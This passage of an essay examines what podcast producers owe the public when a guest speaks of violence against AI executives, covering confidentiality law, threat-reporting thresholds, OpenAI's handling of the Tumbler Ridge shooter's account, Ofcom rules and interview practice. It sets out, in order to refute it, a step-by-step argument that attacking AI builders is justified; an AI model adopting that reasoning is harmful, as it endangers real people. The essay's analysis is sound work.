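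In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from Cohen's claim that they had broken a promise of anonymity. A newspaper's promise could be legally binding, like anyone else's. The Minnesota Supreme Court then upheld his award of $200,000 in damages.

A guest whose host promised him anonymity and then named him to the police could bring a similar claim, but it would probably fail. Minnesota's judges enforced the promise to Cohen because they thought breaking it had caused an injustice, and few judges would think it unjust to break a promise to prevent a murder. The risk is greater for a producer who names a guest over a vague remark that turns out to be empty, especially if the guest loses his job, as Cohen did.

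A host can avoid most of this by limiting any promise of confidentiality at the start. Fred Brown, writing for the ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), the main American professional body, noted that some people in journalism want a reporter to warn a source that the reporter may need to reconsider a promise. He thought reporters should promise protection only as a last resort. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) likewise advises reporters to weigh the possible consequences before offering confidentiality.

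### Britain and Germany

Section 38B of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 requires anyone with information that they know or believe might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism, or to catch someone involved in one, to give it to the police as soon as reasonably practicable. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

The Act's wide definition of terrorism includes serious violence or serious damage to property, at home or abroad, that is meant to advance a political or ideological cause and to influence a government or intimidate part of the public. A plot to kill an AI executive in San Francisco so that governments would stop AI would very probably qualify, and a plan to burn down a data centre might. If a man lost his job to a chatbot and only wanted revenge on his manager, his plan probably wouldn't qualify.

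British law gives journalists no exemption. They would have to argue that protecting a source was a reasonable excuse, and the courts have not settled whether it is. Prosecutors have used the offence against relatives and friends, including the wife of one of the men who tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005. A BBC researcher testified in 2007 that Mohammed Hamid, who had taken part in a documentary, told her after the attempted bombings that he knew the suspects. She said she had informed managers but had not felt obliged to tell the police. A jury later convicted Hamid of terrorism offences. Prosecutors did not charge the researcher, which may reassure reporters somewhat but does not bind prosecutors in future cases.

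Under Section 138 of Germany's criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, kidnapping, serious arson or certain other grave crimes while there is still time to prevent it must report it to the authorities or to the person under threat. Failing to do so carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. The next section exempts clergy for what they hear as pastors, and gives lawyers, doctors and psychotherapists a limited exemption if they have made a serious effort to dissuade the person. It does not mention journalists. German journalists can refuse to testify in court about their sources, but this does not release them from the duty to report a planned murder.

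The German rule has two sensible features that the British one lacks. Warning the target is enough, so a reporter need not become a police witness. The rule also exempts from punishment anyone who prevents the crime in another way, such as a host who talks a guest out of it. The British duty begins at a lower level of certainty, because the information only has to be something that "might" help.

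### The professional codes

Codes of ethics for journalists are much firmer about promises than about threats. Under the current code of the Society of Professional Journalists, journalists should be careful about making promises, keep the ones they make, and balance the public's need for information against potential harm. The code has no rule on when to call the police. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press observed that nothing in an older version suggested that a source's crimes released a journalist from a promise.

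Britain's National Union of Journalists expects its members to protect confidential sources and lists no exceptions. The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, calls this protection a moral obligation. An article in the NZ Herald goes furthest, saying journalists must protect sources "even at the cost of going to prison themselves". It relies on the case of Bill Goodwin, a trainee reporter who refused to say who had told him about a company's finances. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Goodwin in 1996, but it allowed an exception for an overriding public interest. Because his case concerned a leak about a company's debts, it is a poor guide to what a reporter should do about a planned killing.

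Two sets of rules do deal with threats. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, a journalist who receives a bomb warning or another credible and specific threat must pass it to the authorities as a first priority. Under the German Press Council's code, a journalist may no longer be bound by a promise of confidentiality when the information concerns a crime they have a duty to report.

Editors have long disagreed about how far a promise of confidentiality binds them. While prosecutors were investigating who had exposed the CIA officer Valerie Plame, Time magazine's editor-in-chief gave up a reporter's source after losing in court, and Poynter (2005) recorded a range of positions among other editors. A source who talks about a future killing presents a different problem from a past leak, because the journalist's information can help the intended victim only for a limited time.

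### The case for making the call

The simplest argument for warning is that preventing a death matters more than keeping a source's trust. Its bluntest advocate in *Calling the Cops* (Spivak 2012), a survey of newsroom practice for American Journalism Review, is the Chicago columnist Mike Royko. He was writing about a Washington Post story on an eight-year-old heroin addict. The story won a Pulitzer Prize before it emerged that the reporter, Janet Cooke, had invented the boy. Most critics attacked the Post's editors for believing her, but Royko attacked them for doing nothing to help a child they believed was real. He wrote that he would have demanded the names, called the police and saved the boy, and only then thought about a story.

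In 2005, after someone murdered the husband and mother of a federal judge, Joan Lefkow, the Chicago Tribune's tip line received an email with threatening remarks about another judge. Hanke Gratteau, an editor there at the time, told Spivak that editors discussed it with a lawyer and called the FBI. They handed over a printout but demanded a subpoena before helping further to trace the sender. The paper did not know whether the threat was serious, and Gratteau said it could not take the chance.

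This is a good model, and it is easier to follow than the general debate suggests. The editors separated the information that might save a life from everything else they had. Nobody had promised the sender anything, though, so they did not have to decide whether to break a promise.

David Simon, a former Baltimore Sun crime reporter who created the television series *The Wire*, found a similar separation harder to make. While he and a former detective were researching a book about a Baltimore drug market, somebody stabbed an addict to death, and residents told them who had done it. The two men had assured the neighbourhood that they were not there to inform for the police. When detectives failed to solve the case, Simon gave one of them the alleged killer's street name but refused to identify any witnesses. Police arrested the man, but he was never convicted. Nearly 20 years later, Simon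 was still unsure whether he should have given the police the name.

### The case against, and some replies

Simon rejected Royko's view. "You are a storyteller, not an agent of law enforcement," he told Spivak. He thought a full account of a drug market might do more good than solving one murder. Edward Wasserman, a journalism ethicist, described the press as a kind of sanctuary for people who don't trust the government. If reporters pass on what they hear, those people will stop talking to them, and some reporters will be in danger.

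These arguments are strong for protecting people who talk about drug use, official corruption or a crime they saw, but much weaker for protecting a man who says he is going to kill someone, because the public gains little from giving him a safe place to say it. Simon's case also concerned a murder that had already happened, and his information could only help punish the killer or perhaps prevent a later stabbing. He dismissed the possibility of prevention because the drug war would keep producing victims. That reasoning is hard to accept when a reporter knows who the next victim is.

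Bob Steele, another ethicist, added that reporters cannot work with the police while investigating them. The Syracuse Post-Standard and the sports network ESPN relied partly on this kind of argument after the public learned that both had held a tape related to allegations of sexual abuse against a university basketball coach for nearly a decade without giving it to the police. Michael Connor, the newspaper's editor, still thought that was right because the tape was too weak to publish. A programme about AI seldom investigates the police, so Steele's objection will rarely apply to it.

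Publishing is a poor way to warn the authorities about a threat, although Steele and Simon both said it is usually the best way to tell them something. A broadcast may come weeks too late, and unlike a phone call, it gives the speaker publicity he may want and shows the idea to possible imitators. A journalist's wish to save the story for later should not count for much either. Even Wasserman, who defends the independence of the press, said that exclusivity has no strong ethical standing.

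The most serious practical objection is that warnings could backfire. If dangerous people expect their listeners to report them, they may stop talking. Justice William Clark predicted this about therapy in his dissent in *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards tested the prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states that introduced a mandatory duty to warn for therapists at different times. He estimated that the duty raised homicides by 5 per cent. It is hard to believe that patients' silence alone caused this rise, since people in therapy commit only a small share of murders, and the states may have differed in other ways. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a compulsory rule saves lives.

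Silence does less harm in a podcast interview than in therapy, because the host isn't treating the guest. But a guest who fears being reported may withhold something that nobody else would have heard, which is the best argument for letting hosts use their judgement instead of promising to report every ugly remark.

Most threats are empty, and reporting them has drawbacks. In the invented example of 10,000 people who talk violently about AI, about 204 showed a serious warning sign and 4 of them went on to attack. If hosts reported all 204 and the police prevented half of the attacks, there would be about 100 reports for each attack prevented. There would be about 1,000 if hosts reported everyone who had written a furious post, and about 5 if they reported only people who showed two strong and unrelated signs.

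Whether 100 reports are too many depends on what happens to the harmless people who are reported. A quiet conversation with an officer trained in threat assessment is a small burden compared with saving a life. But sending armed police to the door of a frightened 19-year-old could end very badly, and it could also confirm his belief that the authorities are on the companies' side. Warning the target sometimes does less harm. An AI company's security staff can watch for the guest at the gate without anybody visiting the guest at home, though they may also overreact or make the name public.

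Journalists also have options short of going to the police. Steele suggested that editors consult an independent expert, such as a suicide prevention specialist. Connor, looking back on Syracuse, said his only regret was that his newspaper "basically shut the door on" the man who made the allegations instead of putting him in touch with a victims' advocate.

### The Unabomber's manuscript

In 1995 Ted Kaczynski, whom the FBI then knew only as the Unabomber, sent The Washington Post and The New York Times a 35,000-word attack on industrial society. He had been sending and planting bombs since 1978, and he offered to stop killing if one of the newspapers printed the text. They gave the material to the authorities and spent most of the summer deciding what to do. The attorney general, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, recommended publication. The Post printed the whole text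 on 19 September, and the Times shared the cost. Their publishers said they did so for public safety.

Critics objected that the papers had given in to blackmail and that other killers would demand the same treatment, but no flood of similar demands followed. Investigators had also hoped that a reader would recognise the writer. David Kaczynski's wife, Linda Patrik, had already begun to suspect his brother Ted. When the text came out, David noticed ideas and phrases he knew from Ted's letters, including "cool-headed logicians". He contacted the FBI through a lawyer, and agents arrested Ted in Montana in April 1996.

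The decision was right given what the publishers knew, but it is a poor precedent for interviewing people who talk about violence. The bomber had already killed people, so nobody had to guess whether he meant it. The police didn't know who he was, and publishing the text gave them a way to find out. A podcast host who has a guest's contact details can give them to the police without broadcasting anything. Publication also did lasting harm, because the manuscript still attracts admirers among people who want to destroy modern technology.

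David Kaczynski is as important to the story as the newspapers. He had to decide whether to report his brother Ted based on a writing style, knowing that the state might execute Ted. Ted pleaded guilty in 1998 and received a life sentence.

### "Credible and imminent"

Organisations that handle threats often describe them as "credible" or "imminent". A threat is credible if the speaker seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if he may do so soon. AI companies have had to decide how strictly to apply these words to what people type into chatbots.

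In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026). The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother, her brother and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). In a letter that month, Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, told Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in 2025, but that the company would report the account under its newer criteria (O'Leary, 2026). Sam Altman later apologised to the town. Survivors, families and the province are suing OpenAI. British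 Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Other suits blame its global affairs team, and OpenAI denies their claims (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. On 3 December a judge ordered OpenAI to release most of the chat logs, which may show how clear the warning was.

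OpenAI's rule still refers to an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing for reviewers to find one, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Canada's government has so far chosen disclosure over compulsory reporting. Its Bill C-34, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would make chatbot companies direct a user who expresses an intention to kill to a crisis service staffed by people, and publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), reads this as a duty to publish policies, not to report incidents. The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The law professor Michael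 Geist also preferred openness to a reporting rule, as the title of his *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) shows.

Tumbler Ridge shows the problem with requiring a threat to be imminent before warning anyone. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who asked in June whether she was about to attack might correctly have answered no. Khuram Butt made his last preparations only hours before the London Bridge attack. A journalist who speaks to a guest once, for an hour, is very unlikely to do so in the few days when an attack is near.

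The BBC's test, "credible and specific", suits an interviewer better than imminence. A guest who names an executive and says that he has bought a gun has made a specific threat even if he gives no date. Imminence makes more sense as a test for punishing speech, as in the American law on incitement, because without it the state could jail people for their opinions. A warning doesn't punish anybody by itself, so the threshold for giving one can reasonably be lower.

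Dropping the imminence requirement increases false alarms, but false alarms matter less for a podcast than for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because a podcast has only a few guests and can ask each of them what he meant. A reviewer at OpenAI has to judge from the text and can easily be wrong. When Anthropic reported the South Korean man who had threatened its headquarters, police found that he was apparently joking.

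### What Longview knew in January 2026

Andy Mills and his colleagues had Moreno-Gama's private message about "Luigi-ing" and the long interview in which he took it back. The table compares his words with each threshold.

| Rule | What triggers it | Did the January evidence meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's rule for therapists | A serious threat against an identifiable victim | No. He named nobody, and it was Mills who brought up Altman |
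| Section 38B (UK) | Knowing or believing that information might help to prevent terrorism | Only if the producers believed he might act |
| Section 138 (Germany) | Credible knowledge that someone is planning a murder | No. He described no plan |
| BBC guidelines | A credible and specific threat | No. He gave no target, method or date |
| O'Leary's account of OpenAI's 2025 decision | Credible and imminent planning | No |
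| OpenAI's rule since then | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user leaves out target, means and timing | Probably not, though a cautious reviewer might have wanted to know more |

Longview therefore had no legal duty in the United States to report him, and its evidence would have fallen short of nearly every threshold elsewhere. The British rule is the exception, because it depends on what the producers believed.

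In February, a producer could have made a reasonable case for calling somebody with a warning. Moreno-Gama used the phrase in private, when a reporter asked him to explain a question about violence, so he was not showing off to a crowd. Mangione's alleged crime was a killing, which makes the meaning fairly clear. When Mills gave him an easy chance to reject violence, he paused and said "no comment". His reason for leaving Altman alone was that one person would not make much difference, and he could have changed his mind about that. A call would have taken an hour and perhaps lost the programme a source.

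The case for not calling was also reasonable, and probably stronger. Thousands of people made jokes about Mangione. This man withdrew his when asked, said that peaceful methods had to come first, and agreed to talk to a journalist for an hour, which few people planning a secret attack would do. He mentioned no weapon or travel plans. Longview reported that when Mills asked at the end whether many others wanted to see violence against AI's creators, the man answered that "not too many people would do it". If this were enough to justify calling the police, producers would have to report a large share of the angry young men they interview, and the police would have no way to tell which reports mattered.

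Hindsight has already changed how people read the conversation. Longview's newsletter, written after the arrest, described him as believing that the time had come to use violence, though in the published interview he had said something closer to the opposite. Anyone who reads his "no comment" now knows about the fire at Altman's gate, and will find it hard to see the answer as an awkward teenager dodging a question.

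Given the January evidence, Longview wronged no one by not calling the police, and a producer would not have wronged Moreno-Gama by calling them. Doing nothing further, if that is what happened, is harder to justify. The evidence was too weak for a police report but strong enough for a second conversation with him, or for a call to a threat assessor that did not name him. Either might have shown whether he had somebody in mind. Longview has not said whether it tried them. The newsletter does not mention a promise of anonymity, but the programme called him "Discord Dan", which suggests there was some understanding. If so, an anonymous consultation would have respected it.

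A person who spoke this way is now accused of attempted murder. That one case barely changes the odds that the next guest who talks this way will attack someone, but it makes it much harder for a producer today to say that nobody had thought about what to do.

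## How should an AI programme handle a guest who endorses violence?

No regulator has written rules for guests who think violence against AI companies is justified. But British broadcasters have long had rules about guests who defend other kinds of killing, and their regulator has applied them to interviews. An AI programme can borrow most of these rules, though hardly any podcasts have to follow them.

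### Ofcom's rule on encouraging crime

Ofcom regulates television and radio in the UK. Rule 3.1 of its Broadcasting Code forbids material likely to encourage crime or lead to disorder, but the Code does not ban anyone from appearing. Under the current text, Ofcom's *Section three* (2024), the most important factors are the programme's purpose, the speaker's standing with the audience, and whether anyone challenges the speaker.

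Because the rule covers material that is "likely" to encourage crime, Ofcom doesn't have to show that anybody acted on a broadcast. Under Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2016), a call to action can also be indirect, such as a clear message that listeners have a duty to commit a crime. A guest could come close to that without mentioning violence, by saying that AI will kill everyone's children, that a few people are responsible, and that anyone who understands this has a duty to stop them.

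By 2016 Ofcom had found four broadcasters in breach of the rule, all over religious programmes. On one of them, the satellite channel DM Digital, a scholar speaking live from Pakistan said Muslims had a duty to kill anyone who insulted the Prophet. He also praised the murder of a Pakistani governor, and nobody contradicted him. Ofcom cleared Channel 4 News over an interview with a leader of the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He appeared to invite young British Muslims to join, but the surrounding report made clear what harm the group did.

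American law is much looser. As Popehat's *We Should Talk About The Morality of Political Violence* notes, the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the First Amendment protects people who argue that violence is morally right or even necessary. An American podcast can therefore legally air most general praise of an attack, and its editor is usually the only safeguard.

### Three interviews with Anjem Choudary

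In May 2013 two men murdered a soldier, Lee Rigby, on a street in Woolwich, south-east London. Anjem Choudary admitted knowing one of the killers. He was a former leader of al-Muhajiroun, the banned network that Khuram Butt later joined. Within two days of the murder, Channel 4 News, the BBC's *Newsnight* and ITV's breakfast show *Daybreak* had put Choudary on air. Twenty-two people complained, and Ofcom (2014) cleared all three programmes.

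Choudary never quite endorsed the murder, but he refused to condemn it and kept turning the conversation to British foreign policy. On *Daybreak* he said that people in Muslim countries considered the killer "courageous" and "a hero", which is a way of praising an attack by reporting other people's praise. The interviewer, Jonathan Swain, answered that many Muslims he had spoken to were horrified. On *Newsnight*, Kirsty Wark repeatedly pressed Choudary to say that he abhorred the killing. He wouldn't, and viewers learned little from most of the exchange except that he was stubborn. His reply was more revealing when she asked, as her last question, whether it was un-Islamic not to condemn the murder. He said he believed such an action "would not be allowed" for him, but thought there would be a difference of opinion.

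Ofcom accepted that the public had a strong interest in knowing whether Choudary had helped to radicalise the killer. It also gave weight to the presenters' questions and to the other guests, several of them Muslims, who condemned the murder and said Choudary spoke for very few people. But it considered only whether the interviews broke its rules on offence and on protecting children, not whether they had made another attack more likely. Meeting the same standard therefore does not show that an interview is safe. In 2016 a jury convicted Choudary of inviting support for Islamic State, and in 2024 another convicted him of directing al-Muhajiroun. He is serving a life sentence.

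ITV's own guests made the sharpest criticisms of the *Daybreak* interview. Afzal Amin, a Muslim former army officer, said the moderate majority got almost no airtime. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, who studied radicalisation at King's College London, said that many members of the English Defence League, Tommy Robinson's movement, sincerely believed Choudary represented British Muslims. He added that anyone who wanted Choudary's opinions could find them online. ITV had planned a second interview with Choudary that morning, but dropped it after viewers phoned to complain.

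### Whether to cover the guest at all

Ofcom leaves the choice of guest to broadcasters. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips was more concerned with whether to cover extremists at all. Phillips interviewed journalists who had covered the American far right between 2016 and 2018, and some were disgusted to realise they had accidentally spread its ideas. Phillips advises reporters to ask whether an idea has already spread beyond the group that produced it, because if it hasn't, coverage mostly helps it spread.

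By that test, Daniel Moreno-Gama's posts were not worth covering in January 2026, when few people outside two campaign groups had seen them, but they were after his arrest in April. The test would have supported Longview's decision to hold back the interview, though Longview has not said this is why it waited. But it would also rule out a story that alerts people to a danger they haven't noticed. Phillips also relied on journalists' accounts of what had gone wrong, which can't show how much harm the coverage did.

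### Before the recording

The programme should first ask what the public would learn from this guest that it couldn't learn without him. Meleagrou-Hitchens's point about Choudary applies to most people who post angrily about AI, because anyone can already read their views. A guest might be worth having if he can describe something only he went through, such as how a worried student came to think an attack was excusable. But a relative, a researcher or somebody who once felt the same way can often explain it with less risk. The harm from such interviews is better documented than the benefit. In the Sky News experiments, listeners thought the guest had slightly more public support after hearing him interviewed, even when the interviewer challenged him. Nobody has measured how much audiences learn from these interviews.

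A producer should then talk to him off air and ask directly whether he has a particular person in mind, whether he has thought of doing anything himself, and what has changed in his life lately. If he came from a campaign group's forum, its moderators may also know something, as PauseAI's and Stop AI's did about Moreno-Gama. Studies of attackers support asking about targets, weapons, travel and deadlines, but most of them work backwards from attacks that happened, and nobody has tested such screening on podcast guests. The programme should cancel the booking if he admits to considering violence, though a denial proves little, as Paul Hill's case showed.

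The programme has to settle the limits of anonymity before the guest says anything sensitive. Under Section 7 of Ofcom's *Broadcast Code*, broadcasters should normally honour guarantees of anonymity, and Channel 4 tells its programme makers that they need a justification, such as the public interest, for breaking one. A podcast can avoid having to break a guarantee by promising less, for example: "We'll keep your name from listeners. If you tell us that you may hurt someone, or yourself, we may pass on your name and what you said." The producer should get the guest's written agreement and check who he is and where he lives, because a warning that identifies him only by an online username would be little help. These terms may make some guests more guarded, though nobody knows how many.

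The guest's age and state of mind also matter, as they may have in Moreno-Gama's case. Under Ofcom's *Protecting participants in TV and radio programmes*, broadcasters should tell contributors about foreseeable risks to their welfare and take due care of those who may be vulnerable. For this kind of guest, those risks include lasting notoriety, losing his job, and hearing the recording in court. A programme should not book anyone under 18 to defend violence. If an adult has stopped sleeping, seems cut off from his friends or thinks he alone can prevent a catastrophe, the producer should postpone the interview and help him reach someone who can look after him. The producer isn't qualified to diagnose him and doesn't need to. No study has followed such guests afterwards, but postponing an episode does very little harm.

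Someone other than the host should have the power to refuse an interview, because the host found the guest, wants the episode and has probably started to like him. At the BBC, staff who plan to interview a member of Hamas, Hezbollah or Palestinian Islamic Jihad must refer the plan to a senior editorial figure, according to Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*. A two-person podcast has no such figure, but it could ask an editor at another programme and offer to do the same in return. It should also find a threat specialist in advance, since few hosts would know whom to call at short notice. Broadcasters use referral because it is sensible, but no experiment shows that it prevents attacks.

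### The conversation itself

Recording is safer than going out live because an editor can cut material before it is broadcast. The BBC recorded its discussion with Choudary and assessed it against the Code before broadcast. ITV interviewed him live in the street and argued that this made it easy to cut back to the studio if he became gratuitously offensive, but cutting away can't undo what has already gone out. For live programmes with extreme speakers, Ofcom's 2016 guidance suggests a time delay, and staff who understand the speaker's language and can step in. A host who must go live should use a delay and have someone else operate it.

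The best-supported approach is to challenge the guest. In the experiments described earlier, objections cancelled the guest's effect on listeners' own beliefs, though those guests talked about immigration, vaccines and climate change. The Choudary interviews suggest that a demand to condemn an attack usually gets a ritual or defiant answer, and that it is more useful to contradict the guest when he says everybody secretly agrees. The host should have reliable figures ready for this, and should also make the guest talk about the people who would get hurt, including cleaners and security guards.

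The second guest, if there is one, should share the first guest's fear but reject his conclusion. On *Newsnight*, an imam and the head of a Muslim charity answered Choudary. The equivalent here would be a peaceful campaigner for a pause in AI development. Racist violence in Germany spread most easily between similar places, so it seems plausible that frightened listeners will also take calls for restraint more seriously from someone like them, though nobody has tested this.

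The programme should cut anything the guest says about how to carry out an attack, and anything that would help a listener find a target. Rule 3.4 of the Code bars essential details of criminal techniques without an editorial reason, and research on suicide reporting suggests that details of a method are among the most dangerous things to publish. Ordinary newsrooms make mistakes of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, criticised the San Francisco Standard for printing Sam Altman's home address and a picture of the house from outside in a report about possible attacks on it.

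### Publication and what comes after

Many people will see only the title and a short clip. *For Humanity* advertised Sam Kirchner's episode with his boast that he would die for the cause, which made him sound like a martyr before he had answered a question. A clip of the guest speaking alone also closely resembles the unchallenged version in the Sky News experiments, so the programme should include the host's objection in any clip or publish none. The title should describe the subject, and the promotion should leave out the guest's face and most striking line, for the same reason that some newsrooms withhold attackers' names. The guest should not profit either. Ofcom bars broadcasters from paying convicted or confessed criminals to talk about their crimes unless the public interest requires it, and podcasts should extend that rule to anyone who defends an attack.

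A moderator should watch the comments from the first hour, and if nobody can do this overnight, the programme should turn comments off. A long run of approving comments under the episode may do more to make violence look popular than the guest does. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from research on right-wing violence and on what people believe others think. Moderators should save a copy of any threat before they delete it.

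The programme should keep the unedited recording, the messages, the signed terms and the producer's notes where only a few people can access them. PauseAI nearly lost evidence through routine deletion. However, lawyers may later demand the records, and a leak could harm the guest. A fixed deletion date limits these risks, but the programme should cancel it as soon as the guest comes to the attention of the police.

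Finally, the programme should decide before publication what would make it take the episode down. Good reasons might include an arrest, a request from a guest who has changed his mind, or signs that somebody is using the interview to encourage an attack. When the programme removes an episode, it should leave a short explanation in its place and keep the original on file. There is little evidence that removing an old interview prevents violence, so the programme should not count on it.

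### From "AI may kill everyone" to "violence is justified"

A far-right guest usually relies on a few claims that a prepared host can show to be false, but a guest who fears extinction from AI starts from a claim that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all publicly treated as serious. Critics have good objections to the strong version of that claim. Lawfare, for example, judged the central thesis of a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares unproven because it depends on three open questions. That doesn't make the fear absurd, and a host who calls it ridiculous will lose the listeners who most need to hear why it doesn't justify an attack.

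It helps to separate the steps of the argument:

1. Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.
2. Identifiable people are building it and will not stop.
3. It is right to use force against someone who is about to kill innocent people, if nothing else will stop them.
4. Nothing else will stop these people in time.
5. Attacking them would prevent the catastrophe, or at least delay it.
6. So attacking them is right.

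Most people accept the third step when the threat is a gunman in a school, and many researchers give some weight to the first. The host can grant both for the sake of argument and still have many objections.

After the fire at Altman's home, Yudkowsky argued at length against the fifth step in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He points out that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, the others would buy its share of chips. If a researcher were missing, somebody else would soon make the same discovery. He also argues that partial success is worth very little. Stopping one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone everybody's death a little, not save 5 per cent of the people. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer.

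Some of his readers thought the comparison missed that an attacker believes he is removing one of the causes, buying time, or scaring other executives into quitting. Those are better arguments than there are for killing puppies, but a company can replace a chief executive within weeks and hire guards for the others.

An attack would probably also damage the cause. One AI safety campaigner, who had phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them about Kirchner, expects violence to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. He also fears that governments would start to treat AI as a matter of national security, making public oversight and international agreements harder. He relies on research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. He concedes that they studied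 campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, and that a campaign for one law may work differently. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised another doubt, that successful rebels tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was about 80 per cent confident that violent protest fails and 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works.

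Guests often argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. With invented odds, one chance in a million of saving eight billion lives is worth 8,000 lives on average. But if the attack also has two chances in a million of wrecking a treaty that would have prevented extinction, the expected loss is 16,000 lives. Whether the attack helps or harms on average depends on which chance is larger, not on how many lives are at stake.

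The fourth step, that peaceful means are finished, is false. Yudkowsky says he told the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres that an AI built abroad would be just as dangerous. They later added limits on exporting chips, and he thinks it plausible that he had some effect. He also recalls that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons, but treaties slowed the spread without one.

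The estimate in the first step may also be wrong. Liron Shapira, the podcast host, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 50 per cent, but often gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent because he doesn't think anyone can be precise. Such a wide range is reasonable for an unprecedented event, but it is a terrible basis for killing someone. Mowshowitz reports that some AI enthusiasts have called for violence against AI's critics on similar grounds, arguing that AI will cure diseases and anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a private estimate of the lives at stake could justify an attack, it would also justify attacks by these enthusiasts.

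Arguing that violence doesn't work may not be enough to restrain a guest. Moreno-Gama was already making that argument in January and, if the charges against him are true, it did not restrain him for long. A host therefore needs to say that an attack would be wrong as well as useless. As Mowshowitz says, "It would be immoral even if it were effective." He explains that campaigners focus on whether violence works because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. That is true of most audiences but perhaps not of the guest. The essay *Taking political violence seriously* describes a friend who felt an impulse to violence, and argues that condemnation alone doesn't answer people like that.

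A host might ask the guest: "If that executive resigned tomorrow, what would change?" "What if your estimate is wrong?" "Would it be all right for somebody who thinks AI will cure cancer to come after you?"

Asking AI safety campaigners why they aren't bombing data centres, if they really believe their own warnings, does harm. Their opponents often make this argument, and Mowshowitz collected many examples, some of which called the campaigners cowards for staying peaceful. On air, the question works as a dare and teaches anxious listeners that only violent people are sincere. Yudkowsky tells young people who hear it that their opponents taunt them because violence would help the opponents' side. A host who wants to explore the point can ask what keeps the guest, or people who share the fear, from turning to violence.

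### Did Yudkowsky call for violence himself?

In March 2023 TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to agree to stop the largest AI projects everywhere and to track the chips used for them. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement began building a large computing cluster, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents still quote this line, often inaccurately, as a call to bomb data centres.

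Yudkowsky defends himself by distinguishing law enforcement from individual violence. A government announces a rule and its penalty, so people can avoid the penalty by following the rule, while a man with a firebomb gives nobody that choice. Yudkowsky says he spelled out the airstrike because a treaty works best when every country knows in advance that the others will enforce it. He argues that wars have started because a leader misread a vague warning.

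After the attack on Altman, Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer, about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for violence. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira argued that every law ends in force if someone defies it for long enough, so it is misleading to call a whole policy violent because force is one possible outcome. Alioto replied that people work in data centres, and that Yudkowsky's article made no exception for allies or for countries that had never agreed to anything. He also thought Shapira was inconsistent in tracing a path from today's AI to the end of the world while finding it hard to see how talk of airstrikes could affect a reader.

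*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* supports Alioto on one point, since the rogue data centre is in "a country outside the agreement". A participant in an online discussion of the article objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing the treaty. Another replied that a country that flouted the ban on biological weapons could expect retaliation whether or not it had signed. The article also made the extremely grave proposal that governments rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

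A host has good reason to press Yudkowsky on all of this, but the article doesn't endorse attacks by individuals. Like proposals to bomb a hostile state's nuclear plant, it calls for military action, and a programme that refused everyone who supports such action would have to exclude many politicians. The danger is a careless clip, because a listener who hears only the word "airstrike" won't know who is supposed to launch it.

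### Critics of extinction talk

Other critics think warnings of extinction can encourage violence even when nobody mentions force. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed the attack on "AI doomers" who are convinced that computers will destroy humanity. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argued that the movement has a "structural incentive" towards political violence, because it tells anxious young people that a few companies are building something that could end civilisation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported similar accusations from people in Silicon Valley. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who said that promoting the idea of AI ending humanity contributes to the attacks and has to stop.

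Kirchner is the critics' best evidence. In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt recorded statements in which Kirchner treated almost anything he did as justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". Weiss-Blatt argues that any sacrifice looks small if extinction is close. Some people do think this way, and the prospect of extinction is unusually likely to lead them to it because no other harm can outweigh it.

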